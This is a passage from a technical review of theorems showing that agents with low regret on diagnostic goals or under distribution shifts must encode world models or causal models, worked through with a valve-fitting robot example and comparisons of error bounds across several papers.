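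In the table, the two chances are nearly equal at r = 3, so a robot with a regret of 0.1 could choose either. It could make the wrong choice at r = 2 or r = 4 only if its permitted regret were nearly 0.7. If the observer sees the switch at r = 3 and knows only that δ is at most 0.4, P must be between about 0.22 and 0.32. Under the same conditions, the threshold goals left a wider range of 0.22 to 0.40.

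Richens and colleagues use nearly the same procedure in their experiment, because runs are simpler for an agent to handle than thresholds. They say the procedure has weaker error bounds than Theorem 1, but they do not derive those bounds.

### Betting on an exact count

The choice of goals can also make regret matter more. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, offer the agent exactly r successes in N trials or exactly r + 1. From the binomial formula, the ratio of the two chances is

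P(X = r + 1)/P(X = r) = [(N − r)/(r + 1)] × [P/(1 − P)].

It equals 1 when P = (r + 1)/(N + 1), so a perfect agent's switch places P between two neighbouring points on an evenly spaced scale. For an agent with regret below 1/2, Lu and colleagues prove that the error is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + [δ/(1 − 2δ)] × P(1 − P).

The error from the spacing of the scale shrinks as 1/N, but the error from regret doesn't shrink. The table below compares this bound with the general bound of Theorem 1 for P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1.

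| Trials N | Threshold goals (Richens and colleagues) | Exact-count goals (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.083 |
| 50 | 0.068 | 0.039 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.026 |

Exact counts do better in short goals and worse in long ones. With 500 trials, exactly 150 successes and exactly 151 are almost equally likely, and choosing the wrong one loses less than 1% of the achievable probability. A robot with a regret of 0.1 can switch almost anywhere between 139 and 160 successes. Runs don't have this weakness, because each additional success required reduces the chance of completing the run by a large factor.

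All three kinds of goal test the same transition with comparable numbers of trials. Yet for an agent with a fixed regret, the error falls as 1/√n with thresholds, falls as log n/n with runs, and levels off with exact counts. A bound in terms of depth alone therefore depends on the chosen goals as much as on the agent.

### Agents that choose at random

So far the robot has chosen its first action deterministically. The action would reveal nothing about P if the robot chose it by tossing a coin. Cifuentes works out how much randomness a regret below 1/2 permits.

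Suppose that the better of the two alternatives succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε, and the other with probability 1/2 − ε. If the robot chooses the better one with probability q, its regret is at most δ only if

q ≥ 1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

When ε is small, this allows almost any q, because the robot loses little by choosing badly. The robot has to favour the better alternative, with q above 1/2, once ε exceeds δ/(2(1 − δ)). But ε can't be more than 1/2, because no alternative has a chance above 1. If δ is 1/2 or more, ε therefore never exceeds δ/(2(1 − δ)), and the robot never has to favour either alternative. If δ is below 1/2, thresholds far enough from the average number of successes force a preference.

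The observer now looks for the largest k at which the robot is at least as likely to flash its lamp as to sound its horn. Calling this value x and estimating P as x/N, Cifuentes proves that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L/N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

The goals have a depth of 2N + 1, as in Theorem 1. Cifuentes plots an example with P = 0.35, N = 20 and δ = 0.2. For these values, L is 0.98 and the three terms are 0.149, 0.033 and 0.050, so the error is at most about 0.23. Theorem 1 gives a bound of 0.12 for a deterministic robot with the same regret and number of trials.

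The possible error in this example is much smaller. With a regret of 0.2, the robot must favour any alternative that succeeds with a probability above 0.625. The chance of more than 5 successes is 0.75, so it must favour the lamp at k = 5. The chance of at most 8 is 0.76, so it must favour the horn at k = 8. At 6 and 7, neither alternative has a probability above 0.625, so the robot may favour either. The observer's x is therefore 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

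As δ approaches 1/2, L grows without limit, but slowly. At δ = 0.49 it is 3.9, which roughly doubles the main term of the bound compared with δ = 0.2. For any fixed δ below 1/2, the error still falls as 1/√N, so an observer can still learn the environment from an agent that acts a little randomly. The observer needs more access than before, because the procedure uses the probability of each first action instead of a single first action. Someone who could only watch the robot would have to repeat every order many times to estimate these probabilities.

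Cifuentes attributes the limit of 1/2 to two-way choices, which suggests that different goals could raise it. If an order had ten alternatives and one was almost certain to succeed, a robot that picked among them at random would have a regret of about 0.9, so a regret limit of 0.8 would exclude it.

### Are the diagnostic goals too artificial?

Richens and colleagues describe their diagnostic goals as simple either-or navigation tasks. Cifuentes shows, in work on environments that the agent can't fully observe, how little navigation these goals require. Once the robot has sounded its horn or flashed its lamp, it can choose every later action at random and still perform optimally, because the order has no deadline and the robot will eventually fit the valve as often as required. If it visits the small environment's 100 state-action pairs equally often, fifty trials take about 5,000 steps.

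The robot's only real decision is the first one, which requires arithmetic. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agent makes this decision by calculating whether P^r is greater than (1 − P)^m, using probabilities estimated from experience. An agent that stored 2,000 probabilities, did this calculation and otherwise wandered about would be perfect for all the diagnostic goals, but it could be useless at repairing anything on time.

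How surprising the theorem is depends on which goals we assume the agent can achieve. If we assume competence on every goal of depth n, the theorem covers only agents of extraordinary ability, and probably no real system qualifies. The proof uses a much weaker assumption, but this is close to asking the agent for each probability and assuming that it answers correctly, so it is hardly surprising that the agent's policy contains the probabilities. The interesting case is in between, where an agent is good at useful tasks that nobody designed to measure anything.

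Richens and colleagues deliberately leave out deadlines and exact times because reaching a state in exactly three steps, for example, would require a high degree of control over the environment. But real tasks usually reward speed, and Cifuentes warns that his result for partly hidden environments might not hold if there is a time penalty.

A time penalty would disturb the diagnostic goals. Suppose each step reduces the value of eventual success by 1%. After seating a valve, the robot is one step from its next attempt, but after dropping one it must walk 50 steps to fetch another. If it can bet on either two successes in a row or two failures in a row, the failures take 49 more steps, which reduces the value of that bet to 61% of what it would otherwise be. A perfect robot now prefers to bet on successes whenever P is above 0.44, while an observer who ignored the penalty would expect it to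 switch at 0.5. The choice depends on the distance to the storeroom as well as on the valve, so the goal no longer isolates one probability. An agent facing a time penalty may well need to know more about its environment than one without, but a proof would have to separate the different things its choices depend on.

Richens and colleagues answer the charge of artificiality more generally by saying that the result could probably be derived from many other sets of goals, and probably from other kinds of task too. They propose searching for simple "universal" tasks as future work. They also suggest that training on such tasks could explain how agents acquire abilities that nobody trained them for, since an agent that had mastered them would, in principle, know enough to handle any task. It might not be able to do so in practice, because an agent can have the knowledge without being able to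 plan with it, as the agent made of a list and a calculator does.

Goals based on runs and exact counts support the claim that other sets of goals would work, but they are no more natural than thresholds. Ordinary orders can sometimes serve the same purpose. Suppose that repairs vary in length, that every step works with the same probability q, and that the observer knows the robot can find an engineer with probability 0.6. If q is 0.9, a perfect robot carries out repairs of up to four steps itself, since 0.9⁴ is 0.66, and fetches the engineer for five or more, since 0.9⁵ is 0.59. The observer can infer from these choices that q is between 0.88 and 0.90, or between 0.86 and 0.92 if the robot's regret may be as high as 0.1. A robot could plausibly receive such orders in a day's work, but the inference relies on the known probability of finding the engineer and on all the steps being equally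 reliable. If each step had its own probability, the same choices would constrain only the products of those probabilities, and the observer could miss an unreliable step because another was very reliable.

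## What follows if the agent succeeds only on some goals, or only on average?

If the agent has no chance of achieving even one of the goals, Theorem 1 places no limit on the error in the world model. The theorem's δ is the largest regret on any of the goals, so that one goal makes δ equal to 1 and the factor (1 − δ) in the bound's denominator equal to zero.

An agent can fail this badly with a fairly good model. Suppose that the valve seats with probability 0.3 and that the robot, after limited experience, estimates 0.35. It is told either to seat r valves in a row or to fail 100 times in a row. A perfect robot tries for the r successes up to r = 29, but this one does so up to r = 41. At r = 41, its chance of meeting the goal is about a millionth of the best possible. Yet its average regret over all r from 1 to 100 is only 0.11, and an observer who finds that it switches after 41 recovers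 a probability of 0.35, which is only 0.05 too high.

### The extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tested this situation in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each state-action pair had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, built a model from what it observed, and planned with that model. The researchers tested ten agents for each number of steps. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices between runs of successes and runs of failures. At every number of steps and every goal depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals.

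The recovered models were still fairly accurate. The table gives their mean absolute error.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Asking the same agent about deeper goals soon stops helping. The error depends mainly on how much experience the agent had, and it roughly halves when the experience quadruples, as the error of any estimate made by counting does. In 2,000 steps an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 20 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 20 tries gives a mean error of 0.07. The procedure seems to recover the agent's own model almost perfectly, along with the mistakes in it. (The paper describes the mean as covering all 2,000 transitions, but the figures fit a mean over the possible ones. Two sets of 20 probabilities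 that each sum to 1 can't differ by more than 0.1 on average.)

Richens and colleagues also found, for each agent, the greatest depth at which its average regret stayed at or below 0.04. Agents with more experience reached greater depths, and the error in their recovered models fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is that depth. Theorem 1 gives the same rate, but it doesn't cover the relation between average error and average regret. This trend is across different agents, so it doesn't conflict with the levelling-off in the table.

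The experiment shows that a world model can still be recovered from an agent whose worst-case regret is 1. It is weaker evidence about agents trained without a model, because every agent tested had an explicit model and used it to plan exactly.

### From average regret to average error

Nayebi proves a bound for agents that are competent only on average, and his agents may also choose at random. The proof starts from one bet. An agent must take branch L, which succeeds with probability u_L, or branch R, which succeeds with probability u_R. If it takes the worse branch with probability w, its regret is exactly

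δ = w × |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R).

In the threshold goals the two chances add up to 1. If m is the distance of either chance from 1/2, the formula becomes

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

For P = 0.3 and ten trials, the two chances at k = 2 are 0.383 and 0.617, so m is 0.117 and the factor multiplying w is 0.38. A robot with a regret of 0.1 on this order may take the worse branch with probability up to 0.26. At k = 4, the chances are 0.85 and 0.15, the factor is 0.82, and the limit falls to 0.12. Cifuentes applies the same relation to one goal at a time. Because regret is proportional to w, we can also average regret over many goals. A low average then limits how often the agent takes the worse branch when the two chances are far apart.

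The estimator uses every threshold instead of searching for one switch. The observer adds up the robot's probabilities of flashing its lamp, the sign that it is betting on more than k successes:

P̂ = (1/N) × [ Σ Pr(lamp at k) − 1/2 ], summed over k = 0, 1, …, N,

and replaces any result outside the range from 0 to 1 by the nearer end. Suppose that P is 0.3, N is 50, and the robot answers perfectly except that it sounds its horn at k = 0. Its regret on that one order is almost exactly 1, and an observer who stopped at the first horn would estimate P as 0. Nayebi's estimator gives 0.27, compared with 0.29 for a robot that makes no mistake.

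Let δ̄ be the average regret over all transitions and all thresholds, each counted equally. For any cut-off γ between 0 and 1/2, Nayebi proves that

average |P̂ − P| ≤ 2t × average √( P(1 − P)/N ) + δ̄/c + O(1/N),

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

The cut-off separates close calls from clear ones. When both chances are within γ of 1/2, a wrong choice barely lowers the robot's chance of success, so the regret limit barely restricts what it chooses. By Chebyshev's inequality, the thresholds for these close calls lie within t standard deviations of the mean. A wrong answer at any of them shifts the estimate by at most 1/N, and together they produce the first term. At the clear thresholds, the average probability of a wrong choice is at most δ̄/c, which is the second term.

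A higher γ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. If every transition had P = 0.3, with 500 trials and an average regret of 0.05, the best γ would be about 0.25, and the two terms would be 0.071 and 0.075. An agent that kept its regret below 0.05 on every diagnostic goal would have a bound of 0.021.

More trials remove the first term but not the second. Even with γ close to 1/2, c is at most 1, so the permitted error never falls below δ̄. For example, suppose the robot thinks the valve seats with probability 0.35 when the truth is 0.3. With 1,000 trials, it chooses wrongly at 50 of about 1,000 thresholds, and its average regret is 0.04. With more trials, its average regret approaches 0.05 and its model's error stays at 0.05. A worst-case limit would exclude this robot at sufficient depth, because its regret at some thresholds approaches 1, but an average limit never does. So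 when only average regret is limited, a deep enough agent need not encode an arbitrarily accurate model unless that average goes to zero.

An agent that has learned nothing can also have a low average regret. For example, a robot might treat every transition as impossible and sound its horn whatever the threshold. For a transition with probability P, it would be wrong at about a fraction P of the thresholds. The probabilities of an action's outcomes sum to 1, so in an environment with 20 states the average P is 1/20, and the robot's average regret is about 0.05. With 1,000 states it would be about 0.001. An average regret on these goals is therefore evidence of knowledge only when it is well below one divided by the number of states.

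### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues address uneven competence by seeking a guarantee about individual transitions. They argue that no agent of limited size can perform well everywhere in a large environment, and that success in a long task often depends on a few bottleneck steps, such as logging in to a website. An agent may therefore succeed even if its model of everything else is wrong.

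A goal set is specific to the transition from s to s' under a if the best achievable probability of each goal depends on P(s'|s,a) and on no other transition probability. The agent needs a regret of at most δ only on such a set, and it may fail at every other goal. This is similar to Theorem 1, whose proof also treats one transition at a time, so its bound already holds for a single valve if the robot is competent on the N orders about that valve. The new result differs in the goals it uses and in having a test of the agent's competence on them.

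The goals are the exact-count orders described earlier, which offer exactly r successes in N trials or exactly r + 1. If the robot's regret is at most δ, choosing "exactly r" implies that

P/(1 − P) ≤ (r + 1) / ((N − r)(1 − δ)),

and choosing "exactly r + 1" gives a matching lower limit. A regret of 0.05 therefore leaves an uncertainty of about 5% in the odds P/(1 − P), however many trials there are. For P = 0.3 and N = 20, a robot with this regret must bet on six successes both against five and against seven. The observer can infer that P is between 0.275 and 0.345 and estimates it as 6.5/21, or 0.310.

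The theorem turns this range into the error of O(1/N) + O(δ) given earlier. Lu and colleagues require δ < 1/2, but only the last steps of their algebra need that condition. The limits on the odds hold for any δ < 1.

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, Lu and colleagues' bound at 20 trials is 0.038, while Theorem 1's is 0.105. The bounds cross at about 1,530 trials, after which Theorem 1's is smaller. Lu and colleagues use n for the number of trials, but Theorem 1 uses it for depth, so putting n = 20 into both formulas wrongly gives 0.15 for Theorem 1 and puts the crossing at about 3,150 trials. They seem to have made this mistake in their experiments. For 100 trials and δ = 0.01, they report that Theorem 1's bound exceeds the actual error by 0.053, but that bound is at most 0.050 for any P. Their bound is still much tighter at 100 trials, though by less than they report.

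#### What the test needs to know

The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability P as an input. It gives the agent the N orders, finds which values of P would make each choice acceptable at regret δ, and certifies the transition if the true P satisfies all these limits. This amounts to checking that the agent's regret is at most δ on every order. The estimate P̂ then comes from the switch alone, without using the true P.

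An auditor who runs this test could also subtract the true P from P̂ to find the error directly, so the theorem's upper limit on that error adds nothing for this agent. The test certifies a model against known dynamics but can't discover unknown ones. Lu and colleagues accept this and call their test a scoped audit. They suggest taking P from a simulator or from logged data, and leave a test that needs only behaviour to future work. Theorem 1 has a related difficulty, because measuring regret requires knowing the best achievable success.

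#### The limit on agents that fail

A further result, their Theorem 3.3, concerns agents outside the certified region. Suppose that the agent's regret is above γ on every goal in some set of depth n, and that a false model makes the same behaviour look competent, with regret of at most δ < γ. Then there must be some state and action for which the false model misjudges the probability of reaching some set of next states by more than

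(γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n),

where V is the best achievable probability of success on a goal in the set. The idea is that if no such probability changes by more than Δ, the probability of anything that happens within n steps changes by at most nΔ, so a small change in the model can't turn a bad choice into a good one. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, V = 1 and n = 20, the false model must misjudge some set of next states by more than 0.0115. The error in any single transition probability can be smaller, as Lu and colleagues note, because the mismatch can be spread across all the possible next states.

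The theorem also states that such a false model can always be constructed, but the proof assumes that the model exists. A robot that neither sounds its horn nor flashes its lamp fails every either-or order, so doing neither is not a good choice in any environment where the order is achievable. The proof also counts only n steps, so it covers goals settled within n steps but not, in general, goals to be achieved "eventually".

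Lu and colleagues use this result to argue that the 1/n term in their upper bound is the best possible for goals of that depth. This holds for the exact-count orders, since a perfect robot's answers only place P between two points 1/(N + 1) apart, but other orders of the same depth can do much better. With ten trials, there are 210 ways to arrange four successes and 252 ways to arrange five. Suppose that the horn alternative accepts j of the 210 arrangements and the lamp alternative accepts all 252. A perfect robot then switches where P/(1 − P) = j/252. Varying j places a P of 0.3 between 0.298 and 0.302, while the exact-count orders place it between 0.27 and 0.36. For a robot with a regret of 0.05, the new orders give a range of about 0.29 to 0.31, and only a lower regret would narrow it much further.

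#### Certified transitions in practice

In the main experiment, ten agents each took 4,000 random steps in an environment of 20 states and 5 actions. They built a model from these steps and guessed uniformly for anything they hadn't visited. Lu and colleagues then tested 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The error on certified transitions fell as the number of trials rose, and a curve of the form 1/n plus a constant fitted it better than 1/√n. Without the filter, the error stayed high.

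At δ = 0.01, 26% of transitions passed with 25 trials, 7.3% with 100 and 3.2% with 400. At δ = 0.15, 35% passed even with 400 trials.

These rates are close to what luck would produce. In 4,000 steps an agent tries each state-action pair about 40 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.063. By a rough calculation, about 25% of such estimates would be accurate enough to pass with 25 trials and δ = 0.01, and about 8% with 100 trials. The filter selected the transitions for which the agent's random sample happened to be accurate. Their error falls as the number of trials grows largely because the test then accepts a narrower range of estimates. The experiment confirms that the filter works, but it doesn't show that agents learn bottleneck steps better than others, because a random walk does not make estimates of those steps more accurate.

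Lu and colleagues tested an agent in a maze of 625 states after 30,000 random steps, with δ = 0.1 and 100 trials. They then placed a key and a door at transitions the test had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reached the key and the door reliably, but on the way to the pen and paper it kept walking into walls and got stuck in loops. This illustrates how an auditor could mark out where a plan is safe, though it is only one pair of tasks, with the objects placed according to the test results.

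Their results for an environment based on Atari games are harder to reconcile with the theorem. At δ = 0.01, the reported mean error rises from 0.028 with ten trials to 0.053 with a hundred. With a hundred trials, the theorem bounds the error for certified transitions at 0.008. Either the mean includes transitions that failed the test, or the set-up breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

### Can an imperfect agent keep one regret limit at every depth?

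The claim that any regret limit below 1 forces an arbitrarily accurate model assumes that the agent stays within its limit however deep the goals become. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that imperfect agents can't do this. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns deterministic Markov policies, which choose each action using only the current state and the goal. It states that if such a policy is not optimal, then for every δ below 1, its regret exceeds δ on some goal.

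The proof uses goals in which the agent repeats its mistake. In the earlier example, the robot that fetches the engineer when it should attempt the repair has a regret of 0.18. If it is told to deal with 24 such machines in turn and makes the same mistake each time, its chance of success is 0.82²⁴ of the best possible, or less than 1%, so its regret is above 0.99.

However, "deal with one machine" and "deal with 24 machines" are different goals, and a goal-conditioned policy can act differently on them. A robot that makes mistakes on the first goal may make none on the second, but the proof assumes that it acts the same way on both.

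The conclusion is true anyway for policies without memory, for a simpler reason. Suppose the robot is told to press a button at its bench and later pull a lever at the same bench. A deterministic robot without memory always does the same thing at the bench, so it can never do both, however well it knows its environment. Its regret is therefore 1 at a depth of only 2. The agents in Theorem 1 can use the whole history, so the proposition doesn't apply to them.

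An imperfect agent with memory can satisfy the limit. For example, a robot could have the exact value of every transition probability but, given an either-or goal, choose the first alternative whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best. If it then carries out that alternative perfectly, it loses at most δ on each diagnostic goal, however long the goal is. On an ordinary long goal, it would have to avoid accepting a slightly worse option at each stage, because the losses would multiply.

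This robot's knowledge must be exact, so its only fault is in how it chooses. If an agent keeps its regret below a fixed δ < 1 on the diagnostic goals at every depth, the error bound in Theorem 1 shrinks to zero as depth grows, and the policy determines every transition probability exactly. Suppose instead that the robot believes P is 0.31 when it is 0.3. Its largest regret on the threshold goals is then 0.66 with 1,000 trials, 0.985 with 10,000, and indistinguishable from 1 with 100,000. An agent that estimates probabilities from finite data will almost always be slightly off, so its regret will exceed any fixed δ < 1 at some depth.

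The claim about arbitrary accuracy is therefore correct, but it applies in full only to agents with perfect knowledge. For a real agent, depth and regret can't vary independently. If an agent loses 1% at every sub-goal, then 1 − δ is 0.99ⁿ at depth n. For P = 0.3, the bound in Theorem 1 reaches its lowest value of 0.11 at a depth of about 100 and rises at greater depths.

### The goal-based bounds side by side

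The error due to regret can persist for two unrelated reasons. Nayebi's theorem averages over goals, so an agent can fail completely on a small share of them. Lu and colleagues' theorem uses goals that involve exact counts, and neighbouring counts become almost equally likely as the number of trials, N, grows. The table gives every rate in terms of N, with a goal depth of 2N + 1 except where stated.

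| Result | Assumption about the agent | Error in the recovered model | Does an error proportional to regret remain as N grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, general bound | Deterministic; regret at most δ < 1 on every threshold goal | Worst case, 1/√N | No |
| Richens and colleagues, small δ and large N | As above, with δ much smaller than 1 | Worst case, δ/√N + 1/N | No |
| Cifuentes, runs | Regret at most δ < 1/2 on goals of width 2; depth up to 6N + 1 | Worst case, log N/N | No |
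| Cifuentes, thresholds | May choose at random; regret at most δ < 1/2 on every threshold goal | Worst case, 1/√N | No |
| Nayebi | May choose at random; average regret δ̄ over all transitions and thresholds | Average, 1/√N + δ̄ | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Deterministic; regret at most δ < 1/2 on the exact-count goals for one transition, checked against the true P | Worst case for that transition, 1/N + δ | Yes |

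## Which distribution shifts must an agent handle before its causal model is fixed?

So far the robot has received many different orders in a factory that never changes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the objective fixed and changes the environment instead. Its theorem shows how much of the environment's causal structure we can infer from the choices of agents that still do well after a large range of such changes.

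Levine explains why causal structure matters with the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room warm as long as its output runs to a heater. If someone connects the output to an air conditioner, every fall in temperature triggers more cooling. A controller that succeeded in both cases would have to respond to how its surroundings work as well as to the temperature.

### Causal networks and shifts

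A Bayesian network consists of variables and arrows between them, with no cycles. The parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, and the joint distribution is the product of these:

P(v₁, …, v_N) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(v_N | parents of v_N).

Suppose a damp storeroom can crack the replacement valves. Let Z be 1 if the storeroom is dry and X be 1 if a valve is sound. The network Z → X needs three numbers: P(Z = 1) = 0.5, P(X = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.8 and P(X = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.4. Overall, 60% of the valves are sound.

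A network with the arrow reversed could have the same joint distribution, but the two networks make different predictions when someone intervenes. In a causal Bayesian network, an intervention replaces the distribution of the variable it acts on and leaves the other distributions in the product unchanged. If a manager keeps the storeroom dry, the network Z → X predicts that 80% of valves will be sound, while the reversed network predicts that the figure will stay at 60%.

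Richens and Everitt model distribution shifts as local interventions, which apply a fixed function to a variable's value regardless of any other variable. A local intervention can set X to 0, which cracks every valve, or swap X's values, which makes sound valves cracked and cracked valves sound. More general interventions could make one variable depend on another, which would create a cycle if an arrow already ran the other way. Using them would therefore require knowing part of the network in advance. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. If a careless driver cracks 30% of the valves, sound or not, the shift is a mixture of "set X to 0" and "leave X alone".

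The agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some of the variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. It is told which distribution shift applies and chooses a policy for that shift. Regret, δ, is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best policy, with utility scaled from 0 to 1.

### One probability from one switch

The robot can fit a new valve without inspecting it, which pays 1 if the valve is sound and 0 if not. Or it can keep the old valve, which pays a certain 0.25. Since P(X = 1) is 0.6, an optimal robot fits the new valve. Now suppose that a shift sets X to 0 with probability q. Fitting the valve is then worth 0.6 × (1 − q), and the best action changes when

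0.6 × (1 − q) = 0.25, so q = 0.583.

An observer who knows the payments but not the quality of the valves can vary q, see that the robot switches at q = 0.583, and calculate that P(X = 1) = 0.25/(1 − 0.583) = 0.6. The shift has the same role as the wheel with known odds in the discussion of one-step goals, so the observer doesn't need a long sequence of sub-goals.

If the robot's regret may be as high as 0.02, it can choose either action whenever fitting is worth between 0.23 and 0.27. It can therefore switch anywhere between q = 0.55 and q = 0.617, so the observer's estimate can be anything from about 0.556 to 0.652. A different shift gives a more accurate estimate. If the observer first swaps sound and cracked valves, and then cracks a share q of the resulting valves, an optimal robot switches at q = 0.375. The same regret then allows only estimates between 0.565 and 0.630.

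A robot allowed a regret of 0.25 could install the new valve under every shift, so we could learn nothing from its choices. In Theorem 1 of the goal paper, greater depth compensates for high regret, but this robot makes only one decision.

### From one variable to a network

In Theorem 1 of the causal paper, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the ancestors of the utility, which are the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to the utility. The theorem holds for almost all environments that satisfy two assumptions. One is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that affects the utility. The other is that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment's variables. If one action were always best, the agent could choose it without knowing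 anything about the environment.

The proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards. In the valve example, the observer sets the storeroom to dry and varies the share of valves that the shift cracks. An optimal robot switches at q = 0.6875, which gives P(X = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.8. With the storeroom set to damp, it switches at q = 0.375, which gives 0.4. The two probabilities differ, so there is an arrow from Z to X. Finally, the observer leaves the storeroom alone, recovers the overall figure of 0.6, and solves

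0.8z + 0.4(1 − z) = 0.6

to find that the storeroom is dry with probability z = 0.5.

In a larger network, the observer fixes every variable that isn't on the path being studied. If a variable has many values, a local intervention merges them into two. Each switch in the agent's decision then gives an equation with one unknown. Surprisingly, the observer learns how hidden variables affect one another by seeing only the agent's decision.

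The observer must know the utility function and the list of variables, which must include every common cause of variables on the list. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* therefore interprets the recovered model as the causal relations that the agent's choices imply if an observer describes the world in these variables. Levine raises the related question of whether we can always translate between the variables of two models that make the same predictions.

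The same post objects that real agents have to discover a shift through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent receives a description of it. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger. An agent that can handle unannounced shifts could also handle announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does. The argument is correct, but some agents can't meet the harder condition. If the robot neither saw the valve nor heard about the shift, it would have to follow the same policy every time. The best such policy, which fits the new valve with probability 0.75, has a regret of 0.1875 both when every new valve is cracked and when every one is sound.

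Theorem 3 in the causal paper is the converse. If an agent plans with a causal model whose probabilities are all within a small ε of the truth, its regret grows only in proportion to ε. For example, a robot that believes 65% of valves are sound, when the true figure is 60%, loses at most 0.036 under any mixture of shifts to the valve. Theorem 3 holds for any utility function of the modelled variables. An agent that handles enough shifts for one objective therefore has the information to plan for others, provided they depend only on the ancestors of the original utility, since Theorem 1 recovers only those.

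### How the error depends on regret

Theorem 2 covers agents whose regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. The observer can then estimate every conditional probability to within an error γ(δ). This worst-case bound is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly when δ is small.

The proof, in the paper's Appendix D, shows what else γ depends on. The observer first estimates Q, the difference in expected utility between two actions under the shift of interest. To do this, the observer mixes that shift with an extreme one that makes the other action better, by an amount Δ₀. To first order in δ, the error in Q is at most

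δ × (1 + |Q|/Δ₀).

In the valve example, fitting a new valve is better by |Q| = 0.35 when there is no shift, and keeping the old valve is better by Δ₀ = 0.25 when every new valve is cracked. For δ = 0.02, the formula gives an error of 0.048, close to the range found above. If the old valve yielded only 0.05, the error would be about 0.24, because the robot would lose little by fitting a valve certain to be cracked.

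The observer then converts Q into a probability, which requires dividing by the amount that the variable changes the difference between the actions. For the storeroom, the divisor is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and both figures in the subtraction are estimates with errors. With δ = 0.02, the estimate of P(Z = 1) can be anything from 0.28 to 0.76, although the overall share of sound valves is accurate to about 0.05. Errors can therefore grow a great deal from one step of the network to the next.

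Knowing that the error grows linearly in δ therefore gives little information about its size in a particular environment. Richens and Everitt give explicit limits for Q, but for the probabilities they prove only the rate of growth. The constant depends on the environment, which is what the observer is trying to learn. By contrast, the error bound for goals depends only on the goal depth, the regret and the transition probability itself.

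Allowing for regret can also make the observer miss arrows. The observer includes an arrow from Z to X only if the possible ranges for P(X = 1) with a dry storeroom and with a damp one don't overlap. This rule never adds a false arrow, but it can leave out a real one whose effect is of the same order as δ. Suppose 62% of valves are sound when the storeroom is dry and 58% when it is damp. A robot that ignored the storeroom and always assumed 60% would lose at most 0.0125 under any mixture of shifts. So if we know only that a robot's regret is at most 0.02, we can't tell whether its choices take the storeroom into account.

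The forum post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* argues that Theorem 2 depends on three more unstated assumptions: that the agent's choices are deterministic, that its regret is small for every observation and not only on average, and that it switches actions at a single point. The second seems unnecessary. The regret on one observation, multiplied by its probability, can't exceed the total regret, and the proof only needs a limit on this product.

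Determinism matters because, with no shift, a robot with a permitted regret of 0.02 may reject the new valve about 6% of the time, so an observer who looks for a switch between two certain choices may not find one. If the observer instead records which action is more likely, as Cifuentes does for goals, the estimate can range from about 0.52 to 0.71.

With only two actions, the switch doesn't have to be clean, because a deterministic robot can go back and forth between them only while q is between 0.55 and 0.617. With three or more actions, the robot might choose a third one almost as good as the best. The observer then can't be sure which two actions the switch compares.

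### What each kind of shift reveals

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent under every mixture of local interventions, which is a very large class. The table shows what we can learn from an optimal robot's choices when it handles only some of these mixtures.

| Shifts the robot handles | What its choices reveal |
|---|---|
| None | At least 25% of valves are sound |
| Unmixed shifts to the valve | Between 25% and 75% are sound |
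| Cracking a share q of the valves, for q up to 0.5 | At least 50% are sound |
| Cracking a share q of the valves, for any q | Exactly 60% are sound |
| Any shifts to the storeroom alone | At least 25% are sound, whether it is dry or damp |
| Any mixture of shifts to both | All three probabilities and the arrow |

There are only four unmixed shifts to the valve: leaving it alone, swapping its values, setting it to sound, and setting it to cracked. An observer can get at most four yes-or-no answers from these. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so the observer needs mixtures, which can be varied continuously, to find it exactly.

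The shifts also need to be severe enough to change the best action. A robot's best action is the same for any amount of cracking up to 50%, so handling that whole range doesn't show that it can adapt. Storeroom shifts alone don't change the best action either, because they only move the value of fitting between 0.4 and 0.8. Valve shifts alone reveal the overall 60%, but that figure would be the same if the storeroom had no effect, so the observer needs to combine both kinds of shift.

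A robot that could inspect each valve could fit the sound ones without knowing how many there were. The theorem therefore also assumes that the agent is competent under shifts that hide some of its observations. Richens and Everitt count this masking as a local intervention. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* instead treats it as a further condition on the agent, because masking changes what the decision depends on rather than the value of a variable.

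Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full network. They don't prove a bound for this case. The table suggests that the number of shifts would be a poor basis for such a bound, since infinitely many mild shifts can reveal less than a few well-chosen severe ones.

#### Why only ancestors, and why "almost all"

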